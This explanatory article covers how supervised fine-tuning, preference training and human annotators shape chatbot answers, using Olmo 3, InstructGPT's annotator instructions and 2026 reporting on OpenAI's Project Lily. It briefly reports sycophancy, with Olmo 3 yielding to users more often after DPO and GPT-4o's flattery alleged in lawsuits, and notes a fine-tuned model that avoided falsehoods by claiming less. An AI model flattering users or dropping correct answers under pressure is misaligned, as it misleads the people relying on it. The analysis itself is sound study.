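# How supervised fine-tuning and human annotation shape the way a chatbot selects, weighs and presents what it knows

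## What supervised fine-tuning does to a pretrained model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a vast collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and it acquires most of its factual knowledge. In post-training, developers use example answers and judgements of answers to turn the model into an assistant. Post-training is short by comparison, but it affects much of what a user sees, including which facts come first, how many there are, whether the answer follows a document in the prompt or the model's own memory, and when the model declines to answer. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts.

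### The base model

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because the institute released the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the version with 32 billion weights. Post-training took about nine days, including repeated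 runs with different settings.

A base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, continues text. Given the line "Which city is the capital of Australia?", it may well produce "Which city is the capital of New Zealand?", because quiz pages often list such questions together. It may also produce "Canberra", particularly if the prompt looks like a page where answers follow questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference between a base model and an assistant with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute trained from it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the base model as having "knowledge without behavior".

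That description fits recent base models less well than older ones. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for the training that followed. In *FineInstructions*, Patel and Raffel (2026) went further and converted pretraining documents into billions of synthetic questions and answers, so that a model could train only on these from the start. Comparing a recent base model with its fine-tuned version may therefore understate the effect of training on answers, because the base model has already trained on some.

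### The loss, and a worked example

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. The new text consists of demonstrations: example answers, written by a person or a model, that the training teaches the model to reproduce. For one prompt and one demonstration, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $T$ for the number of tokens in the demonstration, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, is $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The logarithm is natural. Developers average this loss over many demonstrations and change $\theta$ in small steps that lower the average.

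The sum includes only the tokens in the answer. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes a model that searches the web, expresses this as a mask that assigns 1 to tokens in the assistant's reply and 0 to tokens in the instruction or in text that a tool returned. The model is therefore trained in what to write when given a retrieved page, but not in writing the page itself.

Take the question about Australia, with the demonstration "That's Canberra." For simplicity, count it as three tokens.

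| Token | Model's probability | Loss | Upward push (1 − probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That's | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Canberra | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The losses add up to 2.41. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09, the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, and minus the logarithm of 0.09 is also 2.41.

The last column follows from the gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change that training makes. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the gradient with respect to the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It equals the model's probabilities minus a list that has 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so it raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion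 to that token's own probability. If the model had put 0.7 on "Sydney", then the score for "Sydney" would receive most of the total reduction at the second position.

The name gets the hardest push only because the model gave it a low probability. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of its probability, whether the token is a point of style, a fact or a mistake. If the demonstration had been "Probably Canberra.", with probabilities of 0.2 for "Probably" and 0.5 for "Canberra", the total loss would be the same, but the hedge would get the hardest push. If the annotator had mistakenly written "Sydney" and the model had given it a probability of 0.2, training would push just as hard towards the error.

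*ProFit* (2026) points out that the loss lowers the probability of every token absent from the demonstration, including those that would form a valid paraphrase, so making "That's Canberra" more likely makes "It's Canberra" less likely.

Two observations from practice fit this arithmetic. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorted training tokens by the probability the model gave them and by how widely it spread probability over the alternatives. Tokens that contradicted a confident prediction often involved specific entities or errors in the data. The paper identifies these "confident conflicts" as a primary source of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. Its evidence about which words are involved is only qualitative, a set of word clouds.

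*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Olmo 3's predecessor, reports that instructions mentioning a date cutoff were correlated with two bad habits: inventing the date at which the model's knowledge ends, and opening replies with "As an AI language model...". The developers removed these instructions from the training mix for two of the models. The correlation does not establish the cause, but both habits do seem to have come from the same examples.

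### Demonstrations and ratings

People who write demonstrations or judge answers have many names in the industry, including labelers, raters and AI tutors; "annotator" covers them all. Annotators supply the actual words when they write a demonstration, but when they rate, they only score an answer or choose between answers.

Preference training adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer annotators would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert stresses that SFT works token by token, while preference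 training works on the whole response. Annotators can therefore favour an answer that opens with the most useful fact, or one that admits doubt, without anyone having to write it.

Ettinger and colleagues compared using a model's answers as demonstrations with using them in preference pairs. They started from a 7-billion-weight Olmo model that had already been through SFT. When they used answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, as further demonstrations, the average score over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired those answers, as the preferred ones, with rejected answers from a much weaker model, Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9, with most of the gain in mathematics and code. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the score fell from 76.1 to 72.6 with the demonstrations and to 75.5 with the pairs. The developers guess that the strong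 model's answers were worse than the demonstrations Olmo had already seen, so imitating them no longer helped, but that Olmo could still learn from the contrast with even worse answers.

### The order of the stages

The usual order today is SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for SFT followed by RLHF in 2022, and training on checkable tasks was added later. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both use all three stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used Olmo 3's post-training data, reports 2.1 million SFT examples and 150 thousand preference pairs.

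Ettinger and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out training stages. Their 7-billion-weight reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added instead, and 74.1 with both. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

Many developers depart from the sequence. According to *What Broke & Why*, they often skip preference training when the goal is reasoning or tool use. *Marco DeepResearch* goes straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that learned first from a larger one, then went through DPO, and then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT because long runs of reinforcement learning became unstable. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that end in distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. SFT is thus often the first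 stage after pretraining, but a finished assistant may have gone through it several times.

### Who writes the demonstrations now

When developers first applied RLHF to language models, people had to write the demonstrations because no model could write good ones. By 2025, models had taken over most of this work. Lambert writes that synthetic data, or data generated by models, has "largely won" in SFT because strong models produce better answers than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He writes that this shift began with GPT-4-class models, since weaker ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise training data.

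Cheap answers also allowed larger datasets. Lambert's *Lecture 7* lists three well-known ones: Stanford Alpaca (2023), with 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens; Tülu 3 (2024), with about a million prompts and 500 million tokens; and OpenThoughts 3 (2025), with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Alpaca averages roughly 200 tokens per prompt, while OpenThoughts 3, which consists of long written reasoning, averages more than 8,000.

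Developers often use human-written data as a starting set and expand it with model-generated answers. *Grove MoE* (2025) started with one to two million items, a mix of human annotations and openly available material, and greatly expanded them with answers from several models, which another model then checked against a rubric. The paper cites the scarcity and cost of human data. Quality is another reason to use model-generated answers. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), small models improved markedly when the experimenters kept the prompts but replaced the original answers with a stronger model's. The paper attributes the improvement to better formatting and better written-out reasoning, which would make much of the gain a matter of presentation.

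Ratings have shifted less from humans to models than demonstrations have. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's costs less than a cent, and academic studies find that the two perform comparably. But he reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He gives no percentage for the human share of either kind of data, and the detailed accounts come mostly from open models, so the mix of human and model data behind commercial chatbots is uncertain. When a model writes the demonstrations, its earlier tuning shapes which facts they contain and in what order, and human preferences reach the new model indirectly.

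### Two sources of knowledge, one network

A chatbot can get a fact from its weights or from its prompt. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from its weights. Researchers measure it with closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without being shown a text. Contextual knowledge is what the model reads in the prompt, including any documents that a search tool has retrieved. A knowledge conflict occurs when the two give different answers.

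Both kinds pass through the same stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, the activations, that represents the text at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each an attention weight, and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. A head that puts most of its attention weight on a name in a pasted article can carry that name into the answer. Other parts of the layer work on each position separately. Ordinary SFT may alter the model's weights in any of these parts, and there is no separate store of facts that it leaves unchanged.

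How much fine-tuning appears to change a model's activations depends on how the change is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, on 2,000 examples of a logical inference task and compared its activations before and after. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.996 in layer 7 of the model's 26 and 0.960 in layer 22. Chopra then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into thousands of more interpretable features. The similarity between those features was lower, at 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22.

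The raw figures seem to support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training selects a format for using them. The feature figures seem to support it less. Neither set of figures is conclusive, because Chopra's starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so he measured the effect of additional SFT, and because a tool fitted to the old activations will be less accurate on the new ones whatever has changed.

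### Five things an observer can check

"Prioritising and combining knowledge" is too vague to test, but it can be broken down into five things an experimenter can see in a chatbot's answers. Answers to a question such as "Why is Canberra the capital of Australia?" illustrate them.

1. Which facts the answer includes. The rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne will appear in almost any reply; the choice of the site in 1908 may not. A model that starts to mention 1908 after SFT has not necessarily learned it there, since the base model may have held the date all along.

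2. The order and format of those facts. One reply opens with the compromise between the two cities and stops after a sentence. Another works up to it through a bulleted history.

3. Which source wins a conflict. Suppose the user pastes an article that says parliament moved to Canberra in 1930, while the model's weights favour the correct year, 1927. The rival source can also be the user's own opinion. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model gave way to users in this manner, and the rate more than doubled after DPO. Models had produced and judged the preference pairs, so human flattery was not the immediate cause.

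4. Whether the model joins separate facts. "In which city did Australia's parliament sit during the Gallipoli landings?" requires the date of the landings, 1915, and the fact that parliament met in Melbourne until 1927. A model may answer each part correctly on its own and still fail the combined question.

5. When the model declines or hedges. Asked how many people watched the opening of the parliament building in 1927, it can give a figure, give one with a warning, or reply that it does not know. That last reply is a refusal for lack of knowledge, which differs from a refusal on grounds of safety. A confident figure with nothing behind it is a hallucination, a fluent claim that is false or has no support. A model that refuses every hard question will produce few of those, so an experimenter has to count the questions it could have answered as well.

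## InstructGPT: forty annotators and their written instructions

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training its base model, GPT-3, on human demonstrations and human rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training and prints excerpts from the annotators' instructions. At the time, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets customers send prompts from their own software, and customers had to word a prompt so that the text they wanted was a likely continuation. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), early InstructGPT models had been on trial in the API for more than a year when they became the default in January 2022.

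### The annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Candidates first took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. On both tasks, the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7, with a rough threshold of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used these results to make a subjective final choice.

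The test therefore favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. It did not directly test factual knowledge or the ability to check a claim.

Of the nineteen annotators who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The researchers trained the annotators at the start and answered their questions in a shared chat room throughout the project.

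### Prompts, demonstrations and rankings

GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions, so the annotators had to write the first prompts themselves. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several example questions and answers, and others imitated uses that customers had described when applying for access to the API. OpenAI fine-tuned a first model on demonstrations for these prompts and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models. The company then collected up to about 200 prompts from each customer there and removed personal information from the training set.

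The training data came to the following totals.

| Stage | Prompts by annotators | Prompts by customers | Annotators' contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | One demonstration per prompt |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Annotators wrote almost nine in ten of the SFT prompts, while four fifths of the rankings were for prompts from customers. The demonstrations therefore reflect the annotators' idea of what people ask as well as their idea of a good reply. The figure of 11,295 also overstates how much they wrote, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by varying which of its question-and-answer pairs appeared in the prompt.

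Most demonstrations were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Factual questions were a minority. Of the customers' prompts used for rankings, 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, and under 9% asked it to summarise, extract from or answer questions about a supplied text.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

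The researchers trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes, using the loss described in the previous section. The model was overfitting after the first pass, and its loss on demonstrations held back from training no longer improved. But annotators gave higher ratings to models trained for longer. A model can evidently get worse at predicting an annotator's exact words while giving answers that annotators like more.

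The SFT model then wrote most of the answers that annotators ranked, so they chose mainly among replies that imitated earlier demonstrations. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, depending on the number of answers. From these pairs, the researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion weights, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score, $r(x, y)$. For a pair in which the annotator placed answer $y_w$ above answer $y_l$, the loss is

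$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the scores into the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The ranking records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. If an annotator prefers an answer for its one correct date, but the answer is also longer and more polite, the reward model has to learn from other pairs which of these features mattered.

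In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce answers for which the following quantity is high:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The second term penalises the chatbot for moving away from the SFT model. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.02 × 2.3, or about 0.05 points. This stage also started from a model trained on the demonstrations, but one trained for only two passes over them, with some pretraining text mixed in. The demonstrations therefore influenced the finished chatbot through its starting weights, the answers that annotators chose from, and the penalty.

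The final method also mixed some pretraining text into reinforcement learning, because without it the models' scores fell on several public tests. "InstructGPT" refers to the models trained this way.

### What the instructions asked for

The excerpts in the paper come from the instructions for the final evaluation. Under these instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the wording was wrong, and does not ramble or repeat the question. It asks for clarification if the request is too confusing, and it does not take "the president" to mean the president of the United States by default.

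A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. In a summary, it uses only details from the supplied text. If the question rests on a false premise, the answer should correct it. For example, a model fails if it is asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail and replies, "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer does not injure people or damage property, institutions or the environment, which rules out bad practical advice as well as abuse.

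These aims can conflict, and the researchers changed the order of priority between training and evaluation. For training data, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The opposite order would have raised questions that the researchers left for later, such as which requests the model should refuse. For the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". Annotators could still favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

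The annotators thus judged the finished model by a different rule from the one used to train it, so InstructGPT's success in the evaluation reflects more than satisfying its training rule. But the training data could also reward a useful answer that contained an error over a correct but less useful one.

Some of InstructGPT's habits seem to come from particular instructions given to its annotators. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model first said that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might break or be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned this preference.

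Another failure suggests that an instruction has limited effect without examples. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed some of them to experts. The evaluation instructions called for correcting such a false premise, but the researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained one.

### A recipe becomes a shopping list

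The appendix shows five prompts alongside the annotators' demonstrations and two models' answers. One prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe mentions its ingredients within the directions for cutting, frying and filling, and gives an amount only for part of the cheese.

With a typing error corrected, the annotator's demonstration reads "zucchini, beef, onion, mushroom, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper". The annotator chose to leave out the directions and the baking dish, treat the zucchini pulp as part of the zucchini, and list cheese once although the recipe uses it twice. The annotator also left out all amounts, even the half cup of cheese that the recipe does specify.

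GPT-3 continued the recipe with the next step, baking the dish uncovered at 350° until the zucchini was tender, instead of making a list. InstructGPT opened with almost the same baking direction, then gave a bulleted list of ingredients with amounts, such as eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. It invented nearly all of the amounts. The list even includes a cup of chopped zucchini pulp, which a cook would get from the zucchini.

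Both models probably drew on similar recipes from pretraining. The further training changed how InstructGPT used them, but it did not make the model leave out the amounts, as the annotator had. A shopper might well find a list with amounts more useful than names alone, so an annotator who put helpfulness first could have ranked it higher. Under the rule for the final evaluation, the amounts would count against the answer because they were not in the supplied text.

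### The effect of demonstrations alone

For the main evaluation, annotators compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The researchers included a version of GPT-3 whose prompt began with worked examples that encouraged it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate examples, and the team kept the set the reward model scored highest. All the models compared below have 175 billion weights.

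| Opponent | How often annotators preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 after SFT only | 73.4% (± 2) |

Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 did worst. A careful prompt with examples improved its results, SFT on demonstrations alone improved them further, and the full method, which also used rankings, did best.

The size of the first gain is harder to establish because the direct comparison between the SFT model and the prompted GPT-3 appears only in a chart. Indirect evidence comes from versions of GPT-3 that the researchers fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models had quality ratings similar to the prompted GPT-3's and won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which suggests that the annotators' demonstrations gave a considerable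 advantage. The table suggests a smaller advantage. If the SFT model were much better than the prompted GPT-3, InstructGPT should have beaten the prompted GPT-3 more often than it beat the SFT model, but it won 71% of comparisons with the prompted GPT-3 and 73.4% with the SFT model. The margins of error for these two rates overlap, and the rates may come from different sets of comparisons.

Annotators even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The smaller model presumably holds far fewer facts, so its advantage must lie largely in how it responds to requests. OpenAI describes the procedure as a way to unlock capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, and argues that the training was too small to teach much that was new. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day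 is a day of computation at a thousand trillion operations per second. The full method took 60, and GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640. The small share makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but a little training could still have changed what the model was able to do.

The training stages differ more on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. An automatic judge marks whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. An answer that declines to comment can count as true. The results below are for the largest models, prompted with a few sample questions and answers.

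| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After SFT only | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

The demonstrations nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. The SFT model seems to have avoided falsehoods mostly by claiming less. InstructGPT's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table because, according to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic judge overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human judges found the improvement over GPT-3 small but significant.

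Reading comprehension tests give some idea of what SFT left intact. DROP's questions require counting, comparing or calculating from a passage, and its scores measure word overlap with the correct answer. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the SFT model 15.8. With four example passages, they scored 35.3 and 35.9. The SFT model had kept the ability to answer but needed examples to show it. On SQuAD 2.0, which also supplies passages, examples only narrowed the gap. GPT-3 scored 64.3 and the SFT model 57.7 without them, and 69.8 and 65.9 with them.

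The researchers also looked for invented facts in tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, such as summarization. Annotators found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's, averaged over the three model sizes. The paper shows the SFT model's rate only in a chart, without a figure, so this drop measures the effect of the whole method and not of the rankings alone.

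### Whose preferences the model learned

The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (± 1.5), whereas random choices between two answers would have matched about half the time. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another at a similar rate, 73% (± 4). To save money, the InstructGPT researchers usually had only one annotator judge each comparison, so the reward model received that person's choice without any information about whether other annotators would have disagreed.

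Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted the model to the preferences of these annotators and to their own, and they do not claim that either group is the right source. The researchers influenced the model through the screening test, the written instructions and their answers in the chat room. Customers influenced it through their prompts, but they were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The annotators saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

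To test whether the model had merely learned the tastes of about 40 people, the researchers hired more annotators from the same two companies, who produced no training data and took no screening test. The new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They also agreed with one another more often than the original group did, on 77.3% of comparisons (± 1.3), so the screening was apparently not needed for consistent judgements.

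In a second experiment, the researchers divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. (An appendix attaches these figures the other way round, probably by mistake.)

Both results are evidence against the idea that InstructGPT had picked up the quirks of a few individuals, but they are much weaker evidence about people in general. The new annotators came from the same labour market as the old ones, and GPT-3 was easy to beat because it often failed to attempt the task at all. Even a reader with different tastes would prefer the requested shopping list to another line of the recipe. It would have been more revealing to ask outsiders to choose between two competent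 answers that differed in length, caution or choice of facts.

Neither experiment isolated the influence of the researchers' instructions. That would have required collecting data under two sets of instructions, training a model on each, and comparing the answers. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

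## Project Lily: what people who rate ChatGPT's answers are told in 2026

OpenAI published excerpts from the instructions it gave InstructGPT's annotators, but much of what outsiders know about the instructions behind today's ChatGPT comes from a leak. On 14 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media described Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real conversations with ChatGPT and judge the replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them.

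OpenAI finds some of these annotators through a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, and pays them through Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with workers. One annotator reported earning more than $50 an hour for "very rote" work.

### One task

According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the annotator first reads an anonymised excerpt from a conversation and summarises what the user was trying to accomplish. The annotator then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates them from 1 to 7. The conversation comes with a "user memories summary", which describes the user's past exchanges with ChatGPT and can include personal context and sometimes a location.

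Project Lily's annotators thus have more information than InstructGPT's, who saw only the prompt. Someone who asks why Canberra is the capital of Australia may want one sentence for a quiz or several paragraphs for an essay, and the user's earlier questions could show which.

A good reply answers the question in restrained, professional language. Annotators look out for flattery, too many emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak", the stock phrasing typical of chatbots. They also mark down replies that claim human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, for example, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

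Suppose a user asks why a risotto turned gluey. One reply reads, "Great question! As a chef, I like to stop stirring once the rice is creamy, because too much stirring releases too much starch." Another reads, "Too much stirring releases too much starch, so stop once the rice is creamy." Both give the same explanation and advice, but under the leaked guides the first should get a lower score. Training on these scores could teach the model to drop the compliment and the false claim to be a chef, but it would teach the model nothing about starch.

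The rule against flattery can affect facts as well as style, because a model that flatters users may also give up a correct answer when they disagree. OpenAI has a strong reason to discourage flattery, since several lawsuits allege that flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

### Whose conversations the annotators read

Each ChatGPT account has a setting that lets OpenAI use its conversations in this way. It is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Project Lily's annotators therefore presumably see mostly consumers' questions, whereas InstructGPT's customer prompts came from people with access to OpenAI's API.

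OpenAI told 404 Media that a system called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before annotators see a conversation. It acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, it did not answer directly. After the article appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website stating that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old.

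Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action two days after the article appeared, alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

### Whether annotators check the facts

Reports on the leak disagree about whether annotators grade factual accuracy. Tom's Hardware writes that they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that at least one other team does. Other coverage lists accuracy and sourcing among the things annotators judge. Cox describes efforts to make ChatGPT less flattering and less prone to present itself as human, which fits the Tom's Hardware account but does not rule out the other.

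It would not be surprising if separate teams checked accuracy. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes a Mercor job, also at $50 an hour, in which generalists annotate AI search output and look for errors. But such advertisements usually leave out the developer's name, so this job may have nothing to do with OpenAI.

The difference matters for training. Take two equally polished replies, one stating that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, which is correct, and the other giving 1930. An annotator who flags only obvious mistakes has no reason to prefer either. If annotators choose each reply half the time, the average loss for a reward model like InstructGPT's is

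$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the reward model's score for the correct reply minus its score for the false one. This loss is smallest when $d = 0$. From these choices alone, the reward model would learn to score the right and wrong years equally.

### Instructions at Google and Surge AI

Google's annotators do have to judge facts. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic supplies annotators for Google's chatbot Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. One worker described seeing a prompt with two answers, choosing the one that better followed the guidelines, and rating it for any violations. She also had to rate factuality (whether an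 answer was true) and groundedness (whether it cited accurate sources).

Under these criteria, the reply with 1927 should win if the annotator has the time and knowledge to check. Another worker's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that annotators could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise and had to rate the parts they understood, adding a note about their lack of knowledge. One annotator had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, although he said he knew nothing about either.

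Google's contractors also had several people rate the same answers and meet to resolve disagreements. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the rating. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told her that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. Forcing a consensus can hide disagreement as effectively as using a single annotator, as InstructGPT did, so high agreement after such a meeting is weak evidence that the rating is right.

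Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires annotators to train commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. The magazine *Inc.* uncovered the guidelines, which were last updated in July 2024. Under them, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation of how people avoid security. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people that is not insulting. The model can have the same knowledge about burglary in either case, and the rule determines how much of it the model reveals in response to each request.

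Surge told *Inc.* that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, so it is poor evidence of the rules that current chatbots' annotators follow.

### What a score from 1 to 7 can teach

The leaked material does not specify which model OpenAI is training through Project Lily, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. The published reporting also does not establish which stage of training uses the scores, or whether they are used only to evaluate models. OpenAI generally discloses little about such data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers' openness, gives the company 0 for disclosing the main sources of user data it trains on.

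OpenAI could use the scores in at least three ways:

- In evaluation, it could average the scores for two versions of ChatGPT and release the better one. The scores would then influence a decision without directly changing any model's weights.
- In preference training, it could treat a reply with a 6 as preferred to a reply with a 3.
- In SFT, it could keep only the replies with high scores and use them as demonstrations. The annotators would then be choosing the demonstrations but not writing them.

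Google told the Guardian that its annotators' ratings help to assess how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The ratings could still influence models indirectly, since developers may change a model after it gets poor ratings. At least one GlobalLogic worker also entered information into a search product, including chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert on the subject.

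A score can help a model choose among answers it already produces, but it cannot supply a missing fact. If every version of a reply says parliament moved in 1930, rating them from 1 to 7 won't give the model the correct year, 1927. An annotator who writes a demonstration can include the correct year. A written critique in Project Lily can also include it, but the model will learn it from the critique only if OpenAI trains on the critique or uses it to produce a corrected answer.

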